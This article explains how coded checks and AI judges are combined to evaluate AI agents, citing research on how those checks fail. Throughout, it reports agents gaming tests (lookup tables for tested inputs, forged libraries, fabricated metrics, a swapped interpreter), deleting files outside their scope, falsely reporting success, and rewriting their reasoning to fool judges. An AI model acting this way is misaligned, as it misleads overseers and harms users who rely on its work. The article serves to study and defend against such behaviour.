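# Combining coded checks and AI judges to evaluate AI agents, and what follows when the judge can be gamed

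## The two kinds of check and why they are stacked

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model reads a request, calls a tool such as a file editor, a terminal or a booking system, reads the output, and repeats this until it stops or reports that the work is done. People rarely follow each step, and a developer who tries an agent on hundreds of tasks before each release cannot read every result, so much of the checking is automatic. Some checks are ordinary code, and others use a second language model to assess what the first one did. A known weakness of the second kind is that an agent can produce work that passes the second model's assessment without being good.

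Anthropic's 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, supplies much of the vocabulary. A *task* is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. The *transcript* is the full record of one run: the messages, the model's reasoning, the tool calls and their results. The *outcome* is the state of the environment after the run, which may differ from the agent's account of it. For example, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

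A *deterministic check* is code that always returns the same verdict on the same output. A unit test runs a function on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. A linter scans source code for style problems and common mistakes without running it, and a schema validator checks that a document has the required fields in the required format. A tool-call rule searches the transcript for an action the agent was required to take or avoid.

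A *judge* is a language model that receives an output or a transcript and written criteria, and returns a verdict. The criteria often form a *rubric*, a list of weighted items. A judge can give different verdicts on the same output from one call to the next.

A *stack* consists of deterministic checks, one or more judges, and a rule that combines their verdicts into one decision. One such rule is a *gate*, which requires an output to pass every layer. Another is an *override*, which lets the judge accept an output that a deterministic check rejected.

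### The behaviour at issue

Plain failure is fairly easy to catch, but it is harder to catch an agent that departs from what its user wanted when the result still looks like success.

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a check without doing what its designer wanted to measure. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents competition problems along with test files that the agents could read and edit. They counted it as clear reward hacking when an agent special-cased the test inputs or altered the tests or the script that runs them. They put agents that merely deleted the test files after passing in a milder category. Partial methods that happen to work on most test cases fell into a grey area, which they called misaligned but not hacking. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) removes the grey area by using coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, so any pass proves cheating.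 The frontier models of the time cheated frequently on these tasks.

An agent can also complete its task but *act outside its authorised scope* while doing so. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define an overeager action as one that the request does not authorise, even by implication, and that either changes something or reads from a place declared sensitive in advance. In their example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but another is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the production passwords. Three of the four agent products they ran deleted it. A test that checks only whether the rubbish was removed would still pass. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell and Harley (2026) treat staying in scope as a special case of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They study penetration testing, where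 a client pays for an attack on its own systems and a single action outside the agreed targets breaks the terms of the engagement.

*False reports of success* are the most ordinary of these behaviours. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them, and 69.3% of these overstated what the work achieved. Users had noticed all of these errors, so the mix among unnoticed ones could differ. In one session, an agent merged some changes that did pass 225 tests, but it pushed them to the wrong repository and reported "Done". The changes reached the pull request that the user cared about only after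 the user questioned the report.

The errors also seem to lean toward overstating success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, all nine unsupported final reports claimed completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. In four of the nine, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

### A running example

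In an invented example, an online shop has a function, `round_price`, that rounds amounts to whole cents. The shop's policy is to round half a cent up, but the function uses a built-in routine that rounds exact halves to the nearest even digit, so 0.125 becomes 0.12 instead of 0.13. A programmer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The repository contains three tests for the bug, with the amounts 0.125, 2.125 and 4.625.

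The agent adds a small table to the function, listing those three amounts and the answers the tests expect. It leaves the old rounding in place for everything else, so 0.625 still comes out as 0.62. In its report, the agent writes that it has corrected rounding for all amounts and that all tests pass.

| Check | Question it settles | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Linter | Is the code free of style faults and common slips? | Pass: a table of constants is tidy code |
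| Test suite | Do the three tested amounts come out right? | Pass, three out of three |
| Rule against edited test files | Did the agent change any test? | Pass: it changed only the function |
| Schema check on the report | Does the report have a summary, a list of changed files and a test result, each in the right format? | Pass |
| Judge with access to the code change and the report | Does the change remove the cause of the bug, and is the report true? | Fail, if the judge notices the table and sees what it is for |

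Each of the four coded checks gave the correct result for the narrow condition it tested, but nobody had written a check for what the programmer cared about. Under a gate, the decision therefore depends entirely on the judge. If the judge overlooks the table or receives only the report, the stack accepts the fix with five passes out of five, and that score makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

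A single hidden test with the amount 0.625 would also have exposed the table, without a judge. Gabor and colleagues withheld about 30% of each problem's tests for this purpose. If the agent had rewritten the tests instead of the function, the rule on test files would have caught it without any judgement.

### False passes and false fails

A *false pass* is a bad output that a check accepts, and a *false fail* is a good output that it rejects. Each rate has its own denominator:

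- false-pass rate = bad outputs accepted ÷ all bad outputs
- false-fail rate = good outputs rejected ÷ all good outputs

Suppose agents attempt the rounding fix 100 times, special-casing the tests in 40 attempts and repairing the function in 60. A judge that accepts 6 of the 40 and rejects 3 of the 60 has a false-pass rate of 15% and a false-fail rate of 5%. Of the 63 fixes it accepts, 6 are bad, or about 9.5%. That last figure depends on how often agents cheat, so it can rise even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

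The rates also depend on what counts as bad. The test suite in the example made no error about whether the three tested amounts come out right, but it produced a false pass on the question that matters for a stack, which is whether the bug is fixed.

Two literatures use "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite senses. In research on rewards for training, a false positive is an incorrect response that earns a reward, which is a false pass. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, uses the term this way. Papers on detecting hacks usually treat a hack as the positive case, so a false positive is a legitimate solution flagged as a hack (a false fail), and a false negative is a hack that goes unflagged (a false pass). Gabor and colleagues use this second sense when they report one false positive for a GPT-5 judge on their well-specified problems. Detection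 papers may also give recall, the share of bad cases that the detector flags. Yang and colleagues measured a recall of 86.98% for their detector of unfaithful claims, so it missed about 13% of those claims.

### Coverage and cost

Evaluators stack coded checks and AI judges partly because code can settle only what someone has turned into a procedure. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a study of automated compliance checking, argues that a few lines of code can settle whether "logs are retained for twenty-four months", but no amount of code can settle whether "the disclosure is adequate". *Willful Disobedience* (2026) makes the same distinction between rules on file format and rules on tone or harmful content, and recommends assigning each rule to the mechanism that suits it.

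*Truthgate* (2026) includes a pilot study that stacks the two kinds of check in about the simplest way. A small open model worked on repositories whose tests contradicted each other, so it could not honestly finish. The host program re-ran the original tests and logged every file change, which established whether the agent had claimed success against its own evidence. A Claude judge then read the report alongside the host's facts and decided whether the report admitted this, since that depends on what the text means. Together, the two checks distinguish a false "done" that the report hides from one it discloses. The model never hid a failure in 36 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be as high as about 8%.

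The other reason for stacking the checks is to save time and computation. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of instructions that pass from one agent to another, uses coded checks that take microseconds. A judge has to process the output, and often a long transcript, with a large model. Running the coded checks first can avoid many of those calls, and Gabor and colleagues suggest hidden tests as a first filter for this reason. But in their data, some agents special-cased a few inputs and still failed the visible tests, so the judge would never receive those attempts if the filter sent it only passing solutions. Three partial solutions also passed the hidden tests.

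### The advice to use code first

Practitioners have mostly settled on the rule Anthropic recommends, "deterministic graders where possible, LLM graders where necessary", with human review used sparingly to validate the rest. A grader is any logic that scores part of the agent's work. Coded graders are fast, cheap, reproducible and easy to debug, but they can fail a valid answer that takes an unexpected form. An LLM judge can assess open-ended work, but it costs more and needs calibration against human experts.

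The guide illustrates this with an agent that has to fix a security hole in a login page. Tests try an empty password and a missing one, static analysis inspects the code, and a state check looks for the blocked attempt in the security log. Another rule requires certain tool calls, and a judge grades code quality against a rubric. Anthropic says most coding evaluations use only unit tests and one rubric. Its case for layers borrows the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering, in which every layer has holes and the next layer stops what slips through. This works only to the extent that the layers miss different failures.

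OpenAI's *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* gives much the same advice. It recommends starting with lightweight coded checks on the record of the run, adding a rubric where rules are not enough, and using slower checks only when they reduce risk.

*OpenComputer* (2026) provides some evidence for the rule. It compared both methods with human verdicts on 120 tasks in which agents operated desktop software. A coded verifier agreed with the humans on 113 tasks and an AI judge on 95. Part of the gap arose because the code inspected the application's state directly, while the judge worked from the agent's trace and screenshots.

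*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) describes a test of two model verifiers and a narrow rule-based checker on 24 dossiers of evidence about computer networks. The experimenters planted one visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot, in each dossier. Both model verifiers accepted all 24 dossiers, while the rule-based checker rejected them all. However, the experimenters had written that checker for exactly the four types of defect they planted. The coded gate already in place had let every dossier through because no rule covered those defects. The result therefore supports using code for defects that one can name in advance, but gives no reason to expect code to find others.

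In its guide, Anthropic warns against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that nobody foresaw, and says it is often better to grade what an agent produces than the steps it took. That seems right for most tasks, but scope violations occur in the steps, so a check on the product alone would miss the deleted passwords. A rule that forbids particular actions avoids most of this problem, since it leaves every other route open.

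Published practice appears to follow the advice. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, ranks checks from exact assertions (level 1) through linters and schemas, delayed real-world results and model judges (level 4) to human approval. He warns designers, "do not pretend that level 4 is level 1". He also classified 50 published recipes for running coding agents unattended, and found that about 70% relied mainly on the first two levels and 22% on a judge. These figures come from one person's reading of one public catalogue, and they are weak evidence about private systems.

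To follow the rule, someone must first decide which obligations code can settle and which need a judge, and that decision is itself a judgement. *Not Self-Decidable* tested whether language models could make this decision and found that they could not do so reliably. Even when several independent models all called an obligation checkable, that did not guarantee that code could settle it.

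## What deterministic checks prove and how they fail

The advice to use code first assumes that passing a coded check is strong evidence that the agent succeeded. How strong depends on the exact condition the check tests, since a check can be perfectly consistent and still test the wrong thing.

### What a pass proves

A schema validator checks a document, often in the structured text format JSON, against a description of its required structure. A pass proves that another program can read the document, but the values in it may be false. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to train a small predictive model and report three measures of its accuracy. The submission checker looked for three decimal numbers in the report and for a model file. The agent, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, read the checker's code and worked out that the checker never opened the model file.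 It then submitted an empty file and three invented numbers, which passed. Only a separate grader, which recomputed the results on hidden data, exposed the numbers as false.

A pass from a linter or another static analyser proves that the code contains none of the patterns the tool looks for. For a narrow property this can be a strong result, because the tool also checks lines that no test would execute. A type checker, for example, can rule out a class of mistakes for all inputs. Static checks work best on faults with a recognisable form. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) uses them to search agents' code changes for signs of counterfeit software libraries, such as large new directories that imitate a third party's toolkit.

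A passing test proves that the program gave the expected results on the chosen inputs, in the environment where the test ran. The best-known benchmarks for coding agents rely on tests. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, contains 500 problems taken from the bug reports of open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each problem has two sets of tests. The first set fails on the faulty code and should pass once the code is repaired. The second should pass both before and after the repair, and is used to check whether the repair broke anything else. The agent has to pass both sets without seeing them.

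Dan and colleagues call a coding task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes its tests and every other solution fails. Nobody can check this directly because the possible solutions are endless. For each of their 642 tasks, they confirmed that the reference solution passes and an empty code change fails. This rules out test suites that accept everything or reject everything, but little else.

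An assertion on the final state compares the outcome of a run, such as a database record or a set of files, with what should be there. Thaman's grader runs outside the agent's sandbox (the isolated environment where it works), recomputes the expected result and compares it with the agent's, with some tolerance for numbers. When one task feeds into another, the grader also recomputes a digital fingerprint of each intermediate result, so an invented file fails even if its format is right. A pass proves that the state is correct in the respects the assertion covers, regardless of how the agent produced it. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log. It copied the answers from a leftover index file instead, and produced the correct output in two tool calls rather than about eight.

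A rule on the transcript caught that run by searching the log of commands and file accesses for any read of the directory that held the index. A pass proves that no logged event matched a rule. Thaman checked the rules by hand on 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones. Three of the flags were wrong, all on borderline runs in which the agent had listed a directory without using what it found. None of the 50 unflagged runs contained an exploit, but with a sample that small, up to about 6% of all unflagged runs could contain one. The rules also cover only the strategies someone thought to list.

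### Tests that demand too little

The rounding fix passed because testing three amounts was not enough. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) estimated how common this problem is by attacking 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A language model received the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and had to write up to three patches (code changes) that pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran the patches in the benchmark's own environment and discarded any passing patch that repeated the reference fix. Another model then wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan compared the results with those of the reference fix. A task counted as hackable if a patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the reference fix.

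| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable tasks where the difference shows on an input from the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (mean of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference fix (mean of three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The right-hand column is safer to rely on, because a patch that differs from the reference on some unmentioned input may be a legitimate alternative. The rates also depend heavily on the attacker, not just on the tests. The sample is small, with tasks from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects.

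Gupta and Joshi cite an older figure from the same audit, that 28.5% of sampled tasks accepted a known-incorrect patch. Rajan's first version reported 28.6%, or 14 of 49 tasks, but three of those 14 turned out to pass only with the correct fix. The attacker had solved them while trying to cheat, and nobody had compared its patches with the reference. The corrected figure for that attacker is the 22.4% in the table.

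Some of the accepted patches closely resemble the rounding fix. One checked which function had called it and behaved differently for two test functions. Another applied security settings only to the file names that appear in the tests.

An attacker told to cheat shows what a test suite permits, but ordinary agents may do far less. Rajan therefore also examined agent runs that developers had used to train an open coding model. The developers had kept each run because its patch passed the tests. Of 873 patches, 19.4% gave a different answer from the reference fix on a case that the task described, though many of those differences were harmless, such as a change in ordering. No person labelled any of these cases, but a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes. That estimate ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how Rajan combined two model reviews.

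The same approach confirmed only 12 wrong patches (0.9%) among 1,344 that had passed on the public leaderboard of DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. Rajan treats this as a lower bound. TestJack, a separate audit, rejected 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE runs it examined, though it used different models and a different standard of proof. These estimates are too far apart to settle the real rate.

It is also hard to tell how much weak tests inflate scores. Across 134 systems submitted to SWE-bench, the pass rate was almost 29 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap seems to exist because the hackable tasks are easier to pass, honestly or not. Rajan found some evidence of a further effect from the weak tests, but describes it as modest.

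### Tests that reject correct work

A test can also be too strict. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a specific implementation detail. One set of tests imported a function under a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different name crashed before any test ran. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, one original code change fixed three bugs and the tests checked all three, but the agent received a description of only one. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

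The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI reviewed, which it chose because a strong model had failed them. Even if the other 362 problems were flawless, about 16% of the full benchmark would be faulty. The tests are not always at fault, since a fuller problem description would have fixed many of these tasks. OpenAI had a category for tests that check for too much, which it later renamed "underspecified prompts".

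In July 2026, OpenAI retracted its recommendation that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a panel of five engineers per task put the number at 249 (34.1%). Broken tasks include those that pass incorrect solutions as well as those that fail correct ones, so 30% is not a false-fail rate. Weak tests were the engineers' most common choice of main fault for 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

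Dan and colleagues then revised the benchmark. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, which they sorted by main defect.

| Main defect | Usual effect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction never states | False fail | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | False fail | 10 | 5 |
| Fault in the grading code or environment | False fail | 228 | 19 |
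| Tests check too little | False pass | 1 | 33 |
| Instruction gives away part of the solution or tests | Task too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Other | Mixed | 15 | 6 |

About 84% of the affected tasks had defects that can make correct work fail. Many of these defects were in the setup that runs the tests. For instance, 44 runs failed because the old grading code could not install the hidden tests over a file that the agent had also edited. In one of the tasks, every correct solution had to edit such a file. Not every repair changed a grade. Of the 228 repairs to grading code and environments, 223 changed only grading files, and some of these just limited the run to the relevant tests.

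The table probably lists few weak tests because of how people search for defects. People investigate a false fail to find out why a capable agent failed, but a false pass looks like success. Dan and colleagues had a model read failed runs and compare instructions with tests, but their engineers did not write new tests, so the weak ones they missed stayed weak. When Rajan attacked 100 of the revised tasks with Sonnet 5.5, 23 accepted a bad patch. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite database queries but consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

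Strengthening a test to reject wrong answers can easily make it reject correct ones. Rajan asked a model to write new tests to block known bad patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) wrongly rejected the reference fix. Rajan also asked an AI judge whether each test would block its target patch. Running the tests could settle 61 of the judge's "yes" answers, and only 31 of those were right. *R2E-Gym* (2025) describes model-generated tests that accept incorrect patches and reject correct ones. These were rare overall, but they made up as much as 10% of the generated tests for a small subset of problems.

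A more reliable method is to settle every dispute by running code. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), an audit of 2,265 training tasks, never calls a test faulty on judgement alone. To show that a test is too strict, an agent has to write a patch that follows the task description but differs from the reference solution in the disputed detail, and the test has to reject it. Dan and colleagues held their repairs to a similar standard. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the revised instruction, and the repair counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

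Checkers of mathematical answers also reject correct answers when they fail to recognise two forms of the same answer, such as 0.5π and 90°, an example from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). Some designers therefore back them with a model. Gupta and Joshi survey such findings and conclude that the kind of error a checker mostly makes depends on what it tests and who wrote it. Rules that match answers and tests written by models mostly reject correct work, while rules that test a stand-in for the real goal mostly accept incorrect work.

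### Checks of a substitute property

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of a check that tests a stand-in for the real goal. The paper tests language models on logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars and direction of several trains, and the model must find a general rule for which ones go east, for example that a train goes east if it has a red car. The checker tests only whether the proposed rule gives every train in the puzzle the right direction, so a model can also pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding a general rule.

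On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 Nano took this shortcut 184 times and GPT-5 only once. GPT-5 Mini took it 59 times at its highest reasoning effort, 18 times at medium and never at the lowest, so some of the extra computation went into the shortcut. Some answers hid the list inside the syntax of a rule, so they looked like real solutions at a glance.

Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars, keep their colours and other properties, and run the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names does not. Adding more trains to the puzzle would not expose the list, which would only get longer. The renaming check is also deterministic, so the original check failed because of the property it tested, and different code could fix that.

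The shortcuts appeared only in models that had gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a coded check supplies the reward during training. Helff and colleagues had to presume the training method for OpenAI's models. Two of the three Olmo models trained this way took no shortcuts. Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of a smaller model, one with each checker. With the original checker, the model's rewards on the original and renamed puzzles began to separate after about 250 steps and were about 3.5 points out of 10 apart by step 500. With the renaming checker, there was almost no gap. This is good evidence that the weak check caused the shortcuts, though it comes from one kind of puzzle and one model with 7 billion parameters.

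### Checkers that the agent can alter

If a check runs on the same machine the agent has been using, the agent may be able to change the check or something it depends on. The original SWE-bench Pro ran its checks this way, and its grading code restored the test files before running them but not the other software on the machine. To demonstrate the weakness, Dan and colleagues got full marks with a script that left the source code alone and replaced the Python interpreter with a program that prints a passing result.

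Real agents used the same gap less blatantly. When agents running Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight model Inkling could not download a library they needed, they sometimes forged one outside the code change they submitted. These forgeries passed the tests on the agents' own machines, but all of them failed when the revised benchmark copied only the submitted change into a fresh environment and ran the tests there. A fresh environment does not catch a forgery inside the submitted change, so Dan and colleagues also search the changes for suspicious entries and scan the transcripts for tampering with stored libraries.

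The agent also must not have access to the answers. In 25 of 642 runs with an open network, Opus 5 downloaded the repository its task came from. Earlier in the revision, a frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks counted as solved, and only 237 of those successes remained once the site was blocked. The revised benchmark lets agents connect only to the model that drives them, but this cannot stop a model from remembering a solution it saw in training.

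Thaman measured how much such precautions help. The benchmark gave 13 models multi-step tasks, including data processing and log analysis, that they could complete honestly or by taking shortcuts. On the standard tasks, between 0% and 13.9% of a model's runs contained an exploit. On harder versions, which took more work to complete honestly but offered the same shortcuts, the range was 1.2% to 22.3%, and every model's rate went up. The range of 0% to 22.3% that Gupta and Joshi cite combines results from both sets. All 13 models are now at least a generation old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

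Thaman then applied four precautions:

- The grader ran outside the sandbox, read submissions strictly and protected its own files (exploit rate 3.8% with this precaution alone).
- The agent could open only the files that its task required (4.1%).
- The grader verified each intermediate step (4.4%).
- File names or embedded codes changed from one run to the next (5.2%).

The exploit rate fell from 6.5% with none of the four precautions to 0.8% with all of them. Agents completed 82.8% of tasks with the precautions and 83.2% without, so the precautions did not hinder legitimate work. The exploit rates cover every kind of exploit, including skipped steps and copied answers, not just tampering with the checker.

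The problem also occurs outside experiments. OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how their scorer worked.

### The claim that code cannot be gamed

Some researchers have argued that coded checks cannot be gamed. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey in which Srivastava and Aggarwal write that training with coded rewards effectively eliminates reward hacking, because a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. They also mention PRIME, a training method whose developers call exact matching of answers "unhackable".

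An agent cannot persuade a test suite. The suite does not use the agent's report as input, so a confident tone or a clever excuse makes no difference, which is a real advantage over a judge. But an agent can still pass a check without doing the work if it finds another way to meet the tested condition. The table of 16 queries passed, and the test results were correct, because it returned the right result for all 16.

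Proof checkers have the same limit. Lean, a widely used one, can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement but not, as Gupta and Joshi note, that the statement captures the intended problem. The surrounding grader can fail too. In one task from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.1, Rajan's attacker got a proof accepted by turning off part of Lean's checking.

Some coded graders are much harder to game than others. Rajan's attacks succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks in the revised SWE-bench Pro, but on only 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which grades scientific results, Rajan gave an agent up to an hour per task and told it to try at least three kinds of attack. The agent beat none of the 61 graders it finished testing.

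A grader that resists attack can still be wrong. Rajan took the reference results for 40 of the science tasks, damaged them in known ways and submitted them. Five graders accepted a wrong result. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks even when the locations the task asked for were not numbers. None of the attacks had found these five weaknesses.

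Because a coded check is consistent, a loophole that works once will work every time, so it is valuable to an agent that finds it. But an evaluator can reproduce the loophole, close it and confirm the repair by running the code. For each of the 23 hackable SWE-bench Pro tasks, Rajan produced a test that the reference solution passes and the bad patch fails. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends searching for such loopholes before training starts, since a checker is software and can have bugs in any step, from reading the output to awarding the reward. These repairs only close loopholes that someone has found, and Thaman expects them to bring diminishing returns as models discover subtler ones.

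## What a judge reads, how it decides and how often it errs

An evaluator can inspect and repair the code in a coded check, but a judge's verdict comes from a language model's reading of the evidence. The judge's reliability therefore has to be measured, and the results vary widely with what the judge reads and how the question is asked.

### From evidence to score

A judgement begins with a prompt that contains the agent's task, some evidence about the run, and one or more criteria. The judge usually writes a short rationale and then gives a verdict on each criterion, in the simplest case yes (1) or no (0). Ordinary code then multiplies each verdict *v* by the weight *w* of its criterion, adds up the results and divides by the total weight:

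score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

A short rubric for the rounding fix might have four criteria and a pass mark of 0.7.

| Criterion | Weight | Correct verdict | Verdict if the judge overlooks the table of amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change corrects the rounding for all amounts | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Every claim in the agent's report is true | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The change leaves unrelated code alone | 2 | 1 | 1 |
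| The code is readable | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **0.3** | **1.0** |

The correct score is (5×0 + 2×0 + 2×1 + 1×1) ÷ 10 = 0.3, so the fix fails. A judge that overlooks the table gets two criteria wrong, because both depend on the same observation. Even if it got only the first one wrong, the score would be 0.8 and the fix would pass.

A bad fix can also pass because of the weights, even when the judge makes no mistakes. With equal weights, the fix correctly scores 0.5 for meeting two of the four criteria. Adding three easy criteria that it also meets would raise its score to 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71. A designer can prevent this by making the first criterion compulsory.

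Asking about each criterion in a separate call costs more but seems to produce better verdicts. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good items a judge accepts and the share of bad items it rejects. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 70.4% with one call for the whole list and 82.2% with one call per criterion, while Qwen2.5-32B rose from 69.9% to 77.4%. Both models wrote a rationale before giving a verdict, which by itself added about 7 to 9 points. Pan and colleagues suspect that a judge given a long list is more likely to miss individual criteria.

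Splitting the run is riskier than splitting the rubric. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, tried a judge that looked at each step separately and counted a criterion as met if any screenshot showed evidence for it. Over 128 runs, this judge credited 188 criteria that human graders had marked as unmet, compared with 79 for a judge that considered each run as a whole. A judge that looks at one screen without seeing what happened next can mistake partial progress for completion.

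### The choice of evidence

An evaluator can show the judge the final answer, the agent's own account, the whole transcript, the outcome, or some mixture of these.

| Evidence | What it reveals about the rounding fix | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer (the changed code) | The table of three amounts | What the agent claimed and how it worked |
| The agent's report | A claim that all amounts now round correctly | Any independent support for the claim |
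| Whole transcript | The code change, the test runs and perhaps the reason for the table | Any behaviour of the code that nobody tried during the run |
| Outcome (the repaired program, run on new amounts) | 0.625 still comes out as 0.62 | How the agent got there |

Judges are generally more accurate when they see more of the run. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods with five models on 931 phone-agent runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. A method that used only the final screen and its interface text was right on 76.4% to 83.8% of runs, depending on the model. A simple method that used 48 screenshots sampled from the whole run was right on 84.9% to 90.9%. The two methods also used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap. Adding screenshots can lower accuracy if each one has to be blurrier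 to keep the computation about the same. GPT-5-mini scored 91.2% with 16 sharper screenshots and 86.6% with 192 blurry ones.

A judge can also fail to use evidence it has been given. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested customer-service agents in 2,160 simulated conversations about flights and retail orders. In one, a customer asks the agent to cancel a booking that the airline's policy does not allow it to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, the conversation ends politely, and the judge passes the run. When the judge scored each conversation twice, it gave the same verdict on 98.2% of them, but it agreed with a coded comparison of the final database on only 56.2%.

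Human annotators confirmed 11 cases in which the agent made a forbidden change. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the setup, and giving it the policy document or the full transcript didn't help. A judge built on a stronger model passed 6. When Im gave this stronger judge the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations the agent had handled correctly.

A rule that compared whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred caught all 11. This is a little unfair to the judges, because the rule took the required change from the benchmark's answer key, which a real airline would not have. But anyone who logs database writes can check whether a change occurred, and a judge that must infer this from a conversation has worse evidence than necessary.

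Some judges can use tools to search the transcript or inspect files for evidence, but this does not help every model. *AgentHorizon* (2026), by Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, tested judges on recordings of long desktop tasks. With tools, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy rose from 68.6% to 80.9%, while that of the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B fell from 77.6% to 70.4%. The software around each model also changed, so the tools may not fully explain these differences. *AJ-Bench* (2026) sorts the failures of tool-using judges into four types: they skip a tool call they need, call the wrong tool, misread the result, or reason badly from a correct result.

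Evidence about the outcome is harder to dispute than the agent's report, but *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out that it doesn't show the steps the agent took, which is where scope violations occur.

### Changing only the agent's stated reasoning

Many evaluators include the agent's reasoning in the transcript because it explains what the agent was trying to do. It is also the part the agent controls most freely. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) measures how much the reasoning alone influences the verdict.

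The experiment used 800 runs by web agents on 659 tasks such as booking and shopping. Of these runs, 300 came from *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a collection of web-agent runs with expert labels. A separate model rewrote the reasoning at each step and left every action and observation unchanged. Nine judges then assessed the original and rewritten versions. Since the rewriting doesn't change whether a run failed, any rise in the false-pass rate must come from the changed reasoning.

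The most effective kind of rewriting raised the false-pass rates of GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V by 20 to 30 percentage points. The headline figure of "up to 90%" is a relative increase. GPT-4o's rate rose by 27.3 points, a relative increase of 93.8%, which implies that it went from about 29% to about 56%. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini rose less, by 7.8 and 7.5 points respectively in the comparisons reported for them, although this more than doubled o4-mini's low starting rate.

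Poor reading of screenshots explains only part of the effect. When the experimenters replaced the screenshots with text captions, GPT-4o's false-pass rate still rose by 17.5 points. Judges with similar accuracy on the original runs also differed considerably on the rewritten ones, so an evaluator can learn little about this weakness from a judge's accuracy on honest transcripts.

The experimenters tested several remedies:

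- **A warning not to trust the agent's reasoning.** Against the most effective rewriting, this cut the rise from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B.
- **A rubric of key points** that the judge drew up from the task. This helped some judges, less consistently than the warning.
- **More computation.** A majority vote over 32 judgements instead of 4 lowered GPT-4o's relative increase from about 93% to 84%. Longer reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4 up to a point.

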